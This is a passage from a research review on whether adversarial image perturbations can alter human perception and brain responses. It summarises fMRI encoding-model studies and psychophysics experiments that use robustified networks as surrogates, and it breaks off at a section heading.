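Functional MRI (fMRI) lets researchers record brain activity in healthy volunteers without surgery. The scanner measures changes in blood oxygen, which follow the activity of nearby neurons. With enough scans, researchers can fit an encoding model, a program that predicts how strongly a part of the brain will respond to any image. An attacker can use this model as a surrogate for the brain, and would need only a few trials with the person if the model's gradient were close to the brain's own.

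### From scans to a gradient

Shinkle and Lescroart (2025), in *Visualizing and Controlling Cortical Responses Using Voxel-Weighted Activation Maximization*, go through the whole procedure:

1. Scan people while they look at many images. Here they watched two hours of film clips.
2. Feed the same frames to a network that can already classify photographs, and record what its layers compute. This gave about 78,000 numbers, or features, per frame.
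3. For each voxel, the small block of tissue that is the scanner's unit of measurement, find the weights that best predict its response from the features.
4. Check the predictions on clips that were left out of the fitting.
5. Attach the weights to the network as one more layer and run a backward pass to the image. Starting from a plain grey picture, change it 2,500 times in the direction that raises the predicted response.

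If f(x) is the list of features for image x and w is the list of weights, the predicted response is w · f(x). By the chain rule, its gradient is J(x)ᵀw, where J(x) describes how much each feature changes with each pixel. Because only w comes from the brain and J(x) comes entirely from the network, the encoding model may overreact to the same faint pixel patterns as the network.

For still photographs, many researchers use the Natural Scenes Dataset. It contains scans of eight people who each saw 9,000 to 10,000 pictures two or three times over 30 to 40 sessions. At four seconds a picture, 30,000 presentations take about 33 hours. The longest HopSkipJump runs made fewer than 30,000 queries, and each presentation in the scanner produces a response in thousands of voxels.

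### What the scanner averages away

The voxels in that dataset are 1.8 mm wide, and a cube of cortex that size contains more than 100,000 neurons. If a perturbation made half of them fire more and the other half fire less, the voxel's average might not change, even if the person saw something different. In that case, more scans would not help, because the average would not contain the effect. Such an average would probably not show the change at the monkey site that began responding to dogs as if they were pressure gauges.

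The blood-flow response that fMRI measures is also slow. Shinkle and Lescroart averaged the features over two-second windows and predicted each response from what had been on the screen two, four and six seconds earlier, whereas Guo and colleagues counted their monkeys' spikes in a window of a tenth of a second. An fMRI response therefore mixes the first wave of brain activity with later activity. If the brain briefly misread a perturbed image and then corrected itself, the scan could not separate the two stages.

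Even a perfect encoding model would give an attacker only part of the gradient. To change someone's answer, the attacker needs to know

effect of a pixel on the answer = sum over voxels of (effect of the pixel on the voxel × effect of the voxel on the answer).

An encoding model supplies the first factor. The second is unknown, because scanning someone shows which regions respond to a picture but not how much each region contributes to the decision. (This also assumes that everything relevant to the decision shows up in the voxels.)

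### Images and sentences tested on new people

NeuroGen, an early system for designing such images, combines an encoding model with a generator of realistic pictures and adjusts the generator's input to maximize the predicted brain response. Its developers had tried it only on models before Gu, Jamison and colleagues (2023) scanned six new people for *Human brain responses are modulated when exposed to optimized natural images*. The researchers targeted three brain regions, which normally respond most to faces, bodies and written words, respectively. For each region, they chose from 72,000 photographs the 40 with the highest predicted response and 40 with an average one. They also generated 40 synthetic images of each kind.

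The "maximum" images, whether photographs or synthetic, produced significantly stronger responses than the "average" ones in all three regions. The effect was larger in people and regions for which the model's predictions were more accurate. But the synthetic images did not produce stronger responses than the best photographs in the face and body regions. They produced weaker ones in the word region, probably because the generator could draw signs and bottles but not readable text.

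Gu and colleagues then built a model for each of the six people and brought them back about four months later, according to *Personalized visual encoding model construction with small data*. Synthetic images made for a person did not work significantly better than images made for the others in the targeted face region, but they did in three face regions further along the visual pathway, by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations. The small gain isn't surprising, since each personal model was a weighted mixture of the original eight people's models plus a constant. Only nine numbers described how a person differed from everyone else, and the mixture could not capture a weakness that none of the original eight had.

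Shinkle and Lescroart used the gradient to adjust pixels directly, without a picture generator. They report results for two people who saw images designed for five brain regions. In both people, four of the five regions responded more to their own images than to images designed for the other regions, but the difference was statistically significant in three regions for one person and only in the face region for the other. They also designed images using predictions averaged across four people, then showed these images to four other people. The images worked in the face and body regions and in V3, an earlier visual area. So these regions respond partly to the same features in different people, which would help an attacker who can't scan the target.

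The method also works outside the visual cortex. In *NeuroVolve*, Chen, Jamison and colleagues (2025) designed images for the amygdala, a deep brain structure involved in emotion. They report that the amygdala responded as predicted in people whose scans were not used to build the model.

Tuckute, Sathe and colleagues (2024), in *Driving and suppressing the human language network using large language models*, scanned five people reading 1,000 six-word sentences. They used the internal activity of GPT2-XL, a language model, to predict the average response of the brain's language areas. The predictions correlated with the measured responses at 0.38, while even a perfect model would have reached only about 0.56 because of noise in the scans. The researchers then searched 1.8 million sentences for the 250 with the highest predicted response, such as "Turin loves me not, nor will", and the 250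 with the lowest, such as "We were sitting on the couch". New participants read both sets along with ordinary sentences.

| Test | "Drive" sentences, compared with ordinary ones | "Suppress" sentences |
|---|---|---|
| 3 people, selected sentences in mixed order | 85.7% higher | 97.5% lower |
| 4 people, selected sentences in separate blocks | 12.9% higher | 56.6% lower |
| 2 people, sentences rewritten along the model's gradient | 57% higher | no suppression |

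The percentages in the first row look large because the average response to an ordinary sentence is small. The shifts were 0.27 standard deviations up and 0.29 down, measured against the variation between individual responses. But they were reliable, and they didn't appear all over the brain, as they might have if odd sentences had made people more alert. Across all 1,500 sentences, predicted and measured responses correlated at 0.43, and Tuckute and colleagues estimate that a perfect model would have reached 0.62.

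### Predictions that nobody took back to the scanner

Many of the most striking images in this field have been tested only on models. Ratan Murty, Bashivan and colleagues (2021), in *Computational models of category-selective brain regions enable high-throughput tests of selectivity*, scanned four people for about ten hours each. The participants saw 185 pictures at least 20 times each, so the averaged responses had very little noise. The resulting models predicted the responses of a person they had not been fitted to, with a correlation of 0.82. Predictions by professors who had published extensively on these regions reached 0.77, and those by untrained volunteers reached 0.64.

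Much of that accuracy comes from telling categories apart. When the researchers looked only at pictures within one category, such as faces, the models' correlation fell to 0.39 and the professors' to 0.23.

Ratan Murty and colleagues then used the models to search about 3.5 million images for a picture without a face that would strongly excite the face region, and for similar exceptions for the regions that prefer bodies and places. They inspected the top 5,000 images for each region and found none. They also used a picture generator to synthesize images with even higher predicted responses, and these too showed the expected category. Since they found no exceptions to test on people in a scanner, they did not scan anyone.

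This is good evidence about photographs but weaker evidence about images that look like nothing in particular, because the model might be wrong specifically about those, and the generator limited the search to natural-looking pictures. Ratan Murty and colleagues note that the networks they used are vulnerable to adversarial attacks.

Diffusion models, which turn static into a picture in many small steps, have made the images more realistic. A method called BrainDiVE uses the encoding model's gradient to guide each step. *Transformer brain encoders explain human high-level visual responses* (2025) used BrainDiVE to generate 200 images for each group of regions and showed the five with the highest predicted responses. *Natural scene reconstruction from fMRI signals using generative latent diffusion* started with a made-up scan in which one region was active and decoded it into a picture. The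 results in both studies matched what neuroscientists already believed about the regions, but neither study scanned people while they viewed the pictures.

Evaluating images with the same model used to optimize them is risky. For the visual cortex, NeuroVolve also tested its images on a second encoding model, built on a different network, and that model's predictions rose too. This check can catch mistakes that come from one network, but not mistakes that both models learned from the same person's scans.

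*From Activation to Specificity* (2026) describes how researchers now routinely rely on predicted brain responses to images that nobody has seen in a scanner. This is reasonable for finding out which kinds of photograph a brain region prefers. An attacker needs to know how the response changes when a photograph changes by one percent, which is harder to predict.

### Accurate predictions and unreliable gradients

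McNeal and Ratan Murty studied that question in *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes*. They used 14 ordinary networks and scans from the Natural Scenes Dataset to build encoding models of the brain regions that respond most strongly to faces, bodies and places. They then attacked the models with an L2 budget of 5, an average change of about 1.3% per value. They repeated all their analyses with an L-infinity budget of 3/255, or 1.2%, which McNeal, Deb and Ratan Murty (2025) had used in a conference abstract, *Small-scale adversarial perturbations expose key differences between ANN-based vision encoding models*.

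All the ordinary models predicted the scans about equally well, and all were easy to fool. A barely visible change to a photograph of a face could push the predicted response of the face region far outside its normal range, while shuffled noise of the same strength had almost no effect.

McNeal and Ratan Murty regard this as a failure of the models. They reason that the brain should ignore changes this small, because a pilot experiment suggested that people can't see them. That inference is shaky because Guo and colleagues found monkey neurons that responded to changes human viewers detected at close to chance. A real face region might therefore respond to some invisible changes too.

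The disagreement among the models is much better evidence. A perturbation that had a large effect on one ordinary model usually had little effect on the others. Their predictions about the same brain can't all be right, so most of the models must be wrong about most of these perturbations.

Geometry limits how closely the models' gradients can match the brain's on average. McNeal and Ratan Murty found the direction in image space that changes each model's predictions most, and the cosines between different models' directions were close to zero. If 14 such directions were exactly at right angles, the squares of their cosines with the brain's own direction would add up to at most 1. The average squared cosine would then be at most 1/14, so a typical cosine would be at most about 0.27.

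That is an upper bound, and the true figure could be far lower. But by the formula for decision-based attacks, a surrogate with a cosine of 0.27 would be as useful as about 18,000 noise-free answers from the person. Because the models disagree, an attacker can't pick one for its accuracy and trust its gradient, but the models could still be useful.

Wang and colleagues' explanation for monkey neurons also applies to brain-scan models. A model can overweight detail that photographs rarely contain without predicting any worse. Suppose a brain region responds only to feature A, and feature B, a faint texture, varies a hundredth as much as A in ordinary photographs. The output of a model that responds to A plus five times B will still have a correlation above 0.99 with the region's response. But if A and B are equally easy to change, an attacker who follows the model's gradient will mostly change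 B.

Brain data are too limited to rule out many such errors. In Shinkle and Lescroart's models, two hours of film provide 3,600 two-second samples, but each voxel has about 234,000 weights, one for each feature at each of the three delays. Countless sets of weights fit the samples equally well. The fitting procedure, ridge regression, penalizes large weights, which is sensible but isn't based on how the brain works. They also designed their image search to avoid very fine patterns, partly by shifting and rotating the picture slightly at each step. This helps produce images that people can interpret, but it removes the kind of pattern that fools networks.

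The experiments on people fit this account. Tuckute and colleagues could both drive and suppress activity in the language areas with sentences they had selected by predicted response. When they followed the gradient instead, suppression failed, and the results often read like lists of words, which the model had never been fitted to. Gu and colleagues found that their synthetic images did no better than well-chosen photographs in any of the three regions they targeted. The models ranked natural material well, but optimizing beyond it gained little.

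### Models fitted to robustified networks

McNeal and Ratan Murty also built encoding models from robustified versions of ResNet-50. Perturbations with an L2 budget of 5 hardly changed these models' predicted responses. When the researchers raised the budget until the predicted response changed by a fixed amount, the perturbations became visible and made sense. Those designed for the face region made a picture look either more or less like a face, and those meant to raise the response of the place region turned people into parts of the background. The perturbations also affected other models, especially robustified ones, more than random noise of the same size did.

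If the brain resembles these models, the representation explanation is well supported, because the most efficient way to change a region's response would be to change what the picture shows. But adversarial training teaches a network to ignore small patterns whether or not the brain ignores them, so any model built on such a network will tend to need visible changes to shift its predictions. Agreement among the robustified models is also weaker evidence than it seems, since they share one architecture and one style of training. McNeal and Ratan Murty say that their claims are computational and that new experiments on brains must test them.

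An attacker who chooses the most accurate model could even end up with a worse gradient. In the conference abstract, McNeal and colleagues report that robust training made the models harder to fool but worse at predicting brain responses. Letting each prediction depend on only a few of the network's features improved robustness by up to 51% without making the predictions worse.

The best remedy is probably to refit the model on responses to perturbed images, as Guo and colleagues did with monkeys. This is slow with fMRI. Gu and colleagues had to design their images between sessions because, they explain, updating them in real time would be difficult.

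Electroencephalography (EEG), which records electrical activity through the scalp, is fast enough for a closed loop but much blurrier. In *MindPilot*, Li, Xie and colleagues (2026) treat the brain as a black box and estimate a gradient from its responses to earlier images. Real-time recording is expensive, so they ran much of the optimization on a network that imitates a person's EEG. The best of these networks reached an average correlation of 0.34 with real recordings, close to the limit of about 0.39 set by noise in the recordings.

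### Small perturbations and what people report

No published experiment seems to have shown people in a scanner perturbations of about one percent computed on a model of the human brain. The closest experiment is older and used an ordinary network, VGG19. Han, Yoon and colleagues (2019), in *Representation of white- and black-box adversarial examples in deep neural networks*, altered 48 pictures of faces and objects until VGG19 labelled every one a gibbon. They allowed changes of up to 48/255, or 19%, but one of their two attacks stopped as soon as the label changed, so many changes may have been much smaller. Fourteen people saw each picture for 300 milliseconds and pressed a button whenever two in a row were both animate or both inanimate.

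The participants were right 97.5% of the time with clean pictures, and 97.7% and 96.6% of the time with the two kinds of adversarial picture. But the task could not have revealed a successful attack on half of the pictures, because someone who mistook a face for a gibbon would still have called it animate.

Han and colleagues found small differences in brain activity and suggest that the early visual cortex registers adversarial noise and a later stage corrects it. The data are too weak to support this explanation. Brain patterns for clean and altered versions of the same picture had a slight negative correlation, even when the alteration was random noise. Near-identical pictures should produce similar patterns, so the scan data were probably too noisy. Each person saw each version of a picture only twice.

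Nobody has yet shown that using a designed image to drive a brain region changes what people report seeing. Gu and colleagues had participants press a button when a picture repeated, and Shinkle and Lescroart had theirs only look. Even if these studies had asked participants what they saw, anyone who reported a face would usually have been right, because the images designed for face regions contained faces or parts of them. Li and colleagues did collect reports, using people's ratings of their own emotions to steer the images. But because the ratings guided the search directly, the experiment can't show that a change in brain activity caused the change in mood.

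A direct test would be feasible. Researchers could use a robustified model of someone's face region to compute perturbations within a one-percent limit, then measure whether they change that region's response to single pictures. By the usual statistical rule, an 80% chance of detecting a shift of a tenth of a standard deviation would take about 1,600 presentations of clean pictures and as many of perturbed ones. At four seconds each, these would take about three and a half hours in the scanner, and the participant could say after each picture whether it showed a face.

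## Images designed on networks and shown to people

An attacker can also try a transfer attack without brain recordings, by designing images on ordinary image-recognition networks and showing them to people. The search runs entirely on the networks, so a person's noisy responses, fatigue and learning can't disrupt it, but the attack's success depends on how closely the networks match human vision.

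### Cats and dogs at a glance

In 2018, Elsayed and colleagues computed perturbations that fooled ten networks at once, because an image that fools several networks is more likely to fool another. No one had yet thoroughly tested whether such images also fool people. They placed a layer in front of each network that blurs the picture away from its centre, as the eye does, so that the attack couldn't rely on detail a viewer wouldn't see. Each pixel value could change by up to 32/255, or about 12.5%, of its full range, which is easy to see.

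The 38 participants had to tell cats from dogs, spiders from snakes, or broccoli from cabbage. Each picture appeared for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by ten flashes of high-contrast noise. At that speed people got only about three-quarters of the clean pictures right, so even a small influence could change some answers.

Any added pattern can make a picture harder to recognize, so the experiment included two controls. In one, the researchers turned the adversarial pattern upside down. The flipped pattern was just as strong but no longer lined up with the picture. It changed the answers of two test networks on fewer than 1.5% of images. People made more errors with the upright pattern than with the flipped one. Veerabadran and colleagues put the difference at 4 to 9 percentage points when they reported the experiment again.

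In the other control, both of the available answers were wrong. For example, the picture might show an aeroplane with a perturbation towards "dog", and the participant had to choose between "cat" and "dog". In all three pairs, people chose the targeted class more often than chance. The perturbations therefore pushed answers towards the targeted class, which simple damage to the picture would not do.

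The difference persisted when 50 other people had unlimited time to tell cats from dogs. They made errors on 13.5% of the perturbed pictures and 8.9% of those with the flipped pattern. Veerabadran and colleagues therefore concede that the upright pattern may cause part of the effect in the brief displays by covering details that people need.

Wichmann and Geirhos object that the experiment used related classes and a viewing time at which people make many mistakes anyway. The pictures were also 14 degrees wide, so most of each one fell outside the fovea. Wichmann and Geirhos regard the study's best-known image, a cat that looks like a dog after the change, as ambiguous. Elsayed and colleagues say they chose that cat as an illustration because it already resembled a dog, and that they left it out of the experiment.

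These are good reasons not to cite the study as proof that people have adversarial examples. But they don't undermine its narrower finding that some patterns that shift networks' responses also shift people's responses slightly in the same direction.

### Small changes and unlimited time

Veerabadran and colleagues wanted to use much smaller perturbations without limiting viewing time. A person with time to look will call an omelette an omelette even with a faint pattern over it, so the researchers asked a question that people couldn't answer just by recognizing the omelette. Participants saw two altered versions of the same photograph side by side and chose the one that looked more like, for example, a cat. Both images stayed on the screen until they chose.

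The researchers ran three versions of this task online, with nearly 400 people in each, and allowed changes of 2, 4, 8 or 16 out of 255. Each version had a weakness that another one covered:

- One picture was a cat made more cat-like for the networks, and the other was the same cat made less cat-like. The question is natural, but people might simply have preferred the sharper picture.
- One picture had a perturbation towards "cat", and the other had its mirror image. The two patterns had the same strength, but one could still be more noticeable than the other.
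- One picture had a perturbation towards "cat" and the other towards "truck". In some blocks people chose the more cat-like picture and in others the more truck-like one. Sharpness and visibility can't explain why the answers changed with the question, although the question itself is odd.

People favoured the picture that the networks predicted in all three versions. In the third, they favoured it by 5 to 7 percentage points, averaged over the four sizes. Even at 2/255, which is less than the crocodile conjecture allows, people chose the predicted picture on 52% of trials. A network that was not used to make the pictures chose it on 85.3%.

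Careless participants can't account for that gap. They would have had to guess on 94% of trials to lower a true preference of 85.3% to 52%, and they would have failed the catch trials and been removed. An experimenter would also need about 4,900 trials, or four hours of answers, from one person to have an 80% chance of detecting a 52% preference.

The experiment is strong evidence that tiny perturbations can influence people, but only weak evidence that they can make people misidentify a picture. The perturbations affected how participants compared two nearly identical pictures, but when participants had to name what a single picture showed, they made relatively few errors, even at 16/255.

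The networks were also poor surrogates for people. The correlation between an unseen network's preference for each picture and people's preference was only 0.13 to 0.29. A different kind of network helped a little. Veerabadran and colleagues compared a convolutional network, which processes the image with small local filters, with a self-attention network, which can relate distant parts of the image directly. When participants saw one picture made with each, they more often chose the one from the self-attention network. Its perturbations followed object edges more closely, and people tended to prefer pictures whose perturbations had stronger edges.

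### The same viewers and a better surrogate

Robustified networks brought a much bigger improvement. *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo, 2023) compared an ordinary ResNet-50 as a surrogate with three versions trained to resist perturbations with L2 norms of 1, 3 and 10.

The researchers recruited 119 people online and showed them each picture for 200 milliseconds, with no noise afterwards and no time limit on the answer. Participants chose among nine kinds of animal: dog, cat, frog, turtle, bird, primate, fish, crab and insect. The researchers tried L2 budgets of up to 50 but concentrated on 30 or less. A budget of 30 is an average change of 7.7% per value, which is below the 12.5% maximum that Elsayed and colleagues allowed.

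| What the researchers added, at an L2 budget of 30 | Effect on people |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 11.6% errors |
| Random noise | 13.4% errors |
| Untargeted perturbation from the ordinary network | very little |
| Untargeted perturbation from the network trained at 3 | about 90% no longer reported the original animal |
| Targeted perturbation from the network trained at 3 | 60% reported the chosen animal (chance is 11%) |
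| Part of a real photograph of the chosen animal, blended in | no more reports of that animal than without it |

Gaziv and colleagues repeated the untargeted test at a budget of 20 with longer viewing times, up to 800 milliseconds, and the error rates stayed about the same. The targeted attack also worked on arbitrary pictures from outside the original collection, including smartphone snapshots. People reported the chosen animal for these pictures 55% of the time.

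The comparison between surrogates matters more for the access explanation than the 90% figure does. The viewers, starting photographs, budget, search method and network architecture were the same for every surrogate, and only the network's training differed. People seemed almost immune to images made with the ordinary network's gradient, but they changed nearly all their answers when the images were made with the robustified network's gradient. A researcher who tried only the ordinary network would have wrongly concluded that people were robust, when the attack had failed because the surrogate was poor.

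The access explanation predicts this result, because the attacker had a better approximation of the viewer's gradient and achieved far more with the same budget. Robust training probably helps by making a network ignore faint patterns that people also ignore, so the attacker no longer uses the budget on them.

But the gains from more robust training levelled off within this family of networks. The network trained at 1 worked much less well than those trained at 3 and 10, but the one trained at 10 needed a larger budget than the one trained at 3 to have the same effect on people. This could mean that the attack was approaching the limit of human robustness, or only that adversarial training could not make ResNet-50 a better model of people. Gaziv and colleagues describe their effects as lower bounds because they computed them on imperfect models of human vision.

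They also compared people with a second robustified network, which they had trained in the same way from a different random start. Disrupting people's answers as often as the second network's took about twice the perturbation. If the surrogate's gradient matches both targets equally well, people are about twice as robust as the network. But people could also be exactly as fragile as the network, if the surrogate's gradient has half as large a cosine with their gradient as with the network's. The experiment can't distinguish these explanations, because nobody can directly measure the cosine with a person's gradient.

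### Has the picture changed, or only the answer?

At an L2 budget of 30, the perturbation might draw a recognizable dog, in which case a person who answers "dog" is right and hasn't been fooled. Guo and colleagues, a team that included Lee and DiCarlo, had raised this objection to the large changes in the experiment on monkey faces. Gaziv and colleagues acknowledge a related special case in which people are not stable under small changes, citing a 2020 paper by Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*.

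A budget of 30 gives an attacker plenty of room to draw a small animal. The budget limits the square root of the summed squared changes, so the squared changes can total 900. Shifting all three values of a pixel by a quarter of the brightness range adds 3 × 0.25², or about 0.19, to that total. The attacker can therefore shift 4,800 pixels by this much, which is about a tenth of a 224 by 224 picture and enough to fill a square patch about 69 pixels on a side. The crocodile conjecture's budget allows a total of at most 15 for the whole image, enough for a patch about 9 pixels on a side at the same strength.

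Gaziv and colleagues have two replies, neither very strong. The first is that random noise with a norm of 30 hardly affects people. But random noise doesn't depict anything, so people's tolerance of it doesn't show what a carefully placed change of the same size can do. The second is that the median distance between two natural images in their collection is about 132, so the perturbed picture is still far closer to the original than to a typical photograph of anything else. Most of the distance between two photographs, though, comes from backgrounds, lighting and position. Replacing a cat with a dog and keeping the rest of the picture the same could take a much smaller change.

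The blending control is better evidence. Each picture was a distance of 132 from a real photograph of the target, so a budget of 30 let the researchers move it about 23% of the way there, and people still reported the original animal. A budget large enough to add some of the target therefore isn't enough to change what people report. The researchers also measured the budget needed before people chose the target on more than 10% of trials, which was about 9 for the best surrogate and 47 for blending.

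This rules out only a crude way of drawing the target. Blending spreads the budget over the target's whole photograph, including its background, and ignores what is already in the original. A skilled retoucher with the same budget would concentrate on the most important features, perhaps turning a dog's ear into a crab's claw. The robustified network may be doing the same. Gaziv and colleagues say that when they tried to combine two target animals in one picture, the budget forced the network to find clever ways to combine features.

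Elsayed and colleagues, who foresaw this difficulty, could check whether a hurried viewer had made a mistake by asking viewers with more time. If those viewers also answer "crab", experimenters need another way to decide what the picture shows, and they have not agreed on one. The stable error rates at 800 milliseconds suggest that many people were describing what the altered picture showed, since fleeting mistakes should have become rarer with time. The results are therefore good evidence that a better surrogate finds far more efficient ways to change what people see, but much weaker evidence that people are mistaken about what the pictures show.

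That also limits how strongly the study can support either explanation. The improvement with a better surrogate favours the access explanation. But the representation explanation predicts that images that change people's judgements will visibly contain what people report, and the successful images appear to contain features of the chosen animals.

### Guessing what a machine would say

Other experiments used images that fool networks but don't resemble ordinary photographs. In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) showed 200 people patterns such as an orange-yellow blob that the network AlexNet labels "bagel". Participants had to work out which of two labels the machine had given each pattern. When the other label was picked at random, they chose correctly 74% of the time, and 98% of them did better than chance.

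The task got harder when all 48 labels were on the screen, but 88% of participants still beat chance. In another version, the experimenters asked "What is this?" instead of telling participants to think like a machine, and 90% beat chance. Zhou and Firestone conclude that people and networks judge these images in related ways.

Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, reanalysed the data and found much less agreement. With 48 labels, random guessing gives an average of one match in 48 images, so participants who matched the machine twice counted as agreeing with it, as did half of those who matched it once. By this method, 45% of blindfolded participants would count as agreeing. On average, people chose the machine's label for only about 10% of the images, and none of the 335 participants chose it for half or more.

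Both figures are correct. The 88% shows that people's answers are somewhat related to the network's, and the 10% shows how weak that relation is. The 10% is more useful to an attacker.

Dujmović and colleagues then tested whether people were recognizing objects or ruling out unlikely labels. The network classified one image, a glowing orange curve, as a "volcano". Random alternatives are easy to eliminate, but "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp" could also fit an orange curve. With competing labels like these, people's agreement with the network on ten images fell from 49.8% to 28.5%, where chance was 25%. The network chose from all 1,000 labels with more than 99% confidence.

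Zhou and Firestone had anticipated part of this objection. They asked people to choose between the network's first- and second-ranked labels, such as "bagel" and "pretzel", and 91% of participants tended to choose the first. Dujmović and colleagues reply that when a network is over 99% confident, its second-ranked label isn't necessarily the alternative that people find most tempting. Their results with hand-picked labels support this, although the experimenters picked those labels because they seemed tempting.

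The most informative test of transfer attacks used 20 images that nearly all of ten networks labelled the same way. If fooling many networks made an image more likely to fool people, these images should have fooled people often. But when people chose between the networks' label and competing labels, they picked the networks' label slightly less often than chance. Any two networks agreed on an image more than 90% of the time, while a network and a person agreed about 10% of the time.

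An attacker can learn little about people by testing an image on additional ordinary networks, because those networks share weaknesses that people lack. Elsayed and colleagues suspected that using ten networks was important, and it may have been, but the effect on people was still small.

Even perfect agreement in these experiments would not have shown that people can be fooled because, as Wichmann and Geirhos point out, anticipating a network's mistake is very different from making it. Someone can guess that a machine would call an orange blob a bagel without ever mistaking the blob for a bagel.

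### Turning the gradient round to help people

If a robustified network's gradient points towards changes that matter to people, an experimenter should also be able to use it to make pictures easier to recognize. Talbot, Kreiman and colleagues (2025), in *L-WISE*, did this by changing pictures to increase the network's score for the correct label. They flashed animal pictures for 17 milliseconds and asked people to choose among 16 categories. Accuracy rose from 75% for the original pictures to 84% for pictures changed within an L2 budget of 20. Standard methods for improving contrast and lighting, including the automatic setting in Adobe Lightroom, made larger changes to the pictures and had no significant effect.

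The experimenters pushed each picture towards the label it already had, so this result doesn't raise the question of whether the picture's true class changed. It is good evidence that the surrogate's gradient contains information people use, but it can't show that people are vulnerable to attack.

Talbot and colleagues then taught beginners to recognize four kinds of moth, four kinds of skin lesion and two kinds of colon tissue. They started with easy pictures and enhanced them with a budget of up to 8 (an average change of about 2%), then reduced the budget to zero before training ended. The final test used untouched pictures. On moths, learners who had this help scored 60% and those without it scored 47%, where guessing would give 25%. Across the three subjects, learners with the help beat chance by a margin 33 to 72% larger, and their training took 20 to 23% less time.

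Part of the gain came from choosing easier pictures, but enhancement alone raised the moth score from 47% to 58% and the skin-lesion score from 38% to 45%. In one kind of moth, it enlarged the wing spots, which learners could later look for in ordinary photographs. The perturbations must have emphasized real differences between the categories, because a meaningless pattern that happened to trigger the word "moth" would not have helped learners classify photographs without it.

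This supports the representation explanation of what changes people's responses, at least for these surrogates. It doesn't show whether people also respond to meaningless patterns, because images designed on a network trained to ignore such patterns are unlikely to contain them.

### Looking for a still better surrogate

An attacker could fit the surrogate to people's own answers. In a study by Wei and colleagues, who made handwritten digits that divided pairs of viewers, training one network on human answers raised the correlation between its uncertainty about a digit and how much people disagreed about it from 0.08 to 0.74. Further training on one person's answers helped most with the digits that people disagreed about most, which are the ones near a border.

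Collecting 500 answers from one person takes 25 minutes at three seconds a digit, and an attacker with several sessions could repeat the cycle. Wei and colleagues propose a similar cycle, in which the network is used to design the images that would reveal most about a person and is then trained on the answers. They used an image generator to keep the digits natural and did not limit the change from an original, so nobody knows how well a personal surrogate would do if the changes had to be small.

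Picking the most robust network is a less promising strategy. Reznik and colleagues tested whether a network's robustness predicted its agreement with people on images that robustified networks classify differently. Across 17 networks that weren't used to make the images, neither robustness, size, nor ordinary accuracy correlated significantly with agreement. With only 17 networks, a correlation would have to be about 0.5 to reach significance, so the test could have missed a modest relationship. But the estimates ranged from −0.31 to 0.15, which gives an attacker little reason to expect one.

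The four networks used to make the images agreed with people only about half the time, even on images that all ten viewers labelled identically. The design fixes the average score of each opposing pair of networks, but not their individual scores. In a simulation where one network's predictions matched human judgement, that network reached about 86% agreement. None of the real networks stood out like this, so each made errors that people didn't share.

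The finding is compatible with the success of Gaziv and colleagues, because a surrogate can identify some changes that matter to people and still misplace many category boundaries. Reznik and colleagues also used a picture generator instead of small perturbations, and their images were often very different from any photograph, where robust training doesn't constrain a network's responses. All of Reznik and colleagues' networks were trained against L-infinity perturbations. Gaziv and colleagues found that surrogates trained that way had a significantly weaker effect on people than those trained against L2 perturbations, so how a surrogate is trained may matter more than its resulting robustness score.

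Reznik and colleagues mention a suggestion that people, like networks, have individual weaknesses that stay hidden because a single person is so hard to target. Their own experiment shows that targeting can reveal such weaknesses in networks. Networks agreed with people 65 to 72% of the time on images designed to make other networks disagree with each other, but only half the time when they were the ones targeted.

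### How close these results come to the crocodile test

Wichmann and Geirhos set their criteria before Veerabadran and colleagues and Gaziv and colleagues published their studies. Each study meets some, but not all, of the criteria that the 2018 experiment did not meet.

| Term of the test | Elsayed and colleagues | Veerabadran and colleagues | Gaziv and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| No value changes by more than 1% | up to 12.5% | 0.8% at the smallest size | 7.7% on average, with no separate limit per value |
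| At least 100 to 200 milliseconds of viewing | 63 or 71 | unlimited | 200 |
| Unrelated classes | three related pairs | yes, such as cat and truck | nine kinds of animal |
| The person says what the picture shows | yes | no, picks the closer of two pictures | yes |
| Result | 4 to 9 points more errors than with the flipped pattern | 52% chose the predicted picture at the smallest size | 60% reported the chosen animal |

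The 52% preference at 2/255 comes closest to the conjecture in the size of the change, and the 60% at an L2 budget of 30 comes closest in effect. That budget is almost eight times 3.9, the largest L2 change that fits within the conjecture's limit. At 3.9 the effect would be far smaller, since even the best surrogate needed a budget of about 9 to make people choose the target on a tenth of trials.

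A straight line between the results at budgets of 9 and 30 suggests that an attack with an imperfect surrogate would need a budget of about 26 for people to choose the target half the time. That is nearly seven times the conjecture's limit. If the border were flat, a perturbation within the limit could still exist, provided the surrogate's gradient had a cosine of no more than 3.9/26, or 0.15, with the person's. A surrogate with a cosine of 0.15 would be as useful to an attacker as about 5,400 noise-free answers from the person, even though the perturbation it produced would have to be about seven times as large as the smallest one that works.

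The calculation is rough, because borders surely curve over such distances, and it is not evidence that the shorter route exists. But the shorter route can't be ruled out just because today's surrogates don't reach the crocodile conjecture's limit. The ordinary ResNet-50 failed at a budget of 30, but changing its training was enough to make people report a different animal.

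## How robust networks look when attackers get only human-level access

To find out how much of people's apparent robustness comes from limits on the attacker, researchers can attack networks under the same limits, with a thousand or so questions or none, and see how robust the networks appear. They can then attack the same networks with full gradients, which nobody can do with a person, to learn how fragile the networks really are.

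### Fair comparisons

*Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) gives the general argument for equal treatment. Psychologists distinguish competence, what a creature knows, from performance, how it behaves in a particular test. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they stare longer at a puppet show when an object floats in mid-air than when it rests on a surface. Apparently, they know that things fall but have poor control of their hands.

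Removing an obstacle can also confirm that a difference is real. A chimpanzee's vocal tract may be unsuited to speaking English, so researchers taught one chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, sign language instead. Nim learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar, so the vocal tract was not the only obstacle.

Firestone wants people and machines to be held to the same standard when they are compared. A network reads exact pixel values from a file, whereas a person sees the image through a screen and an eye. Some perturbations are too small to change even one pixel value on an ordinary 8-bit display, so if a person ignores them, we learn nothing about how the brain processes images. But Firestone doesn't expect such limits to explain everything that people ignore.

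These limits apply to the observer, while the access explanation concerns the attacker. The argument still applies to attackers, because a robustness score comes from a search for mistakes, and a weak search finds fewer of them. Security researchers have a similar rule. *Back in Black* (Mahmood and Rathbun, 2021) reviews 20 attacks that need no inside knowledge of the network and argues that success rates are comparable only if the attackers worked under the same conditions.

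### One network, four kinds of access

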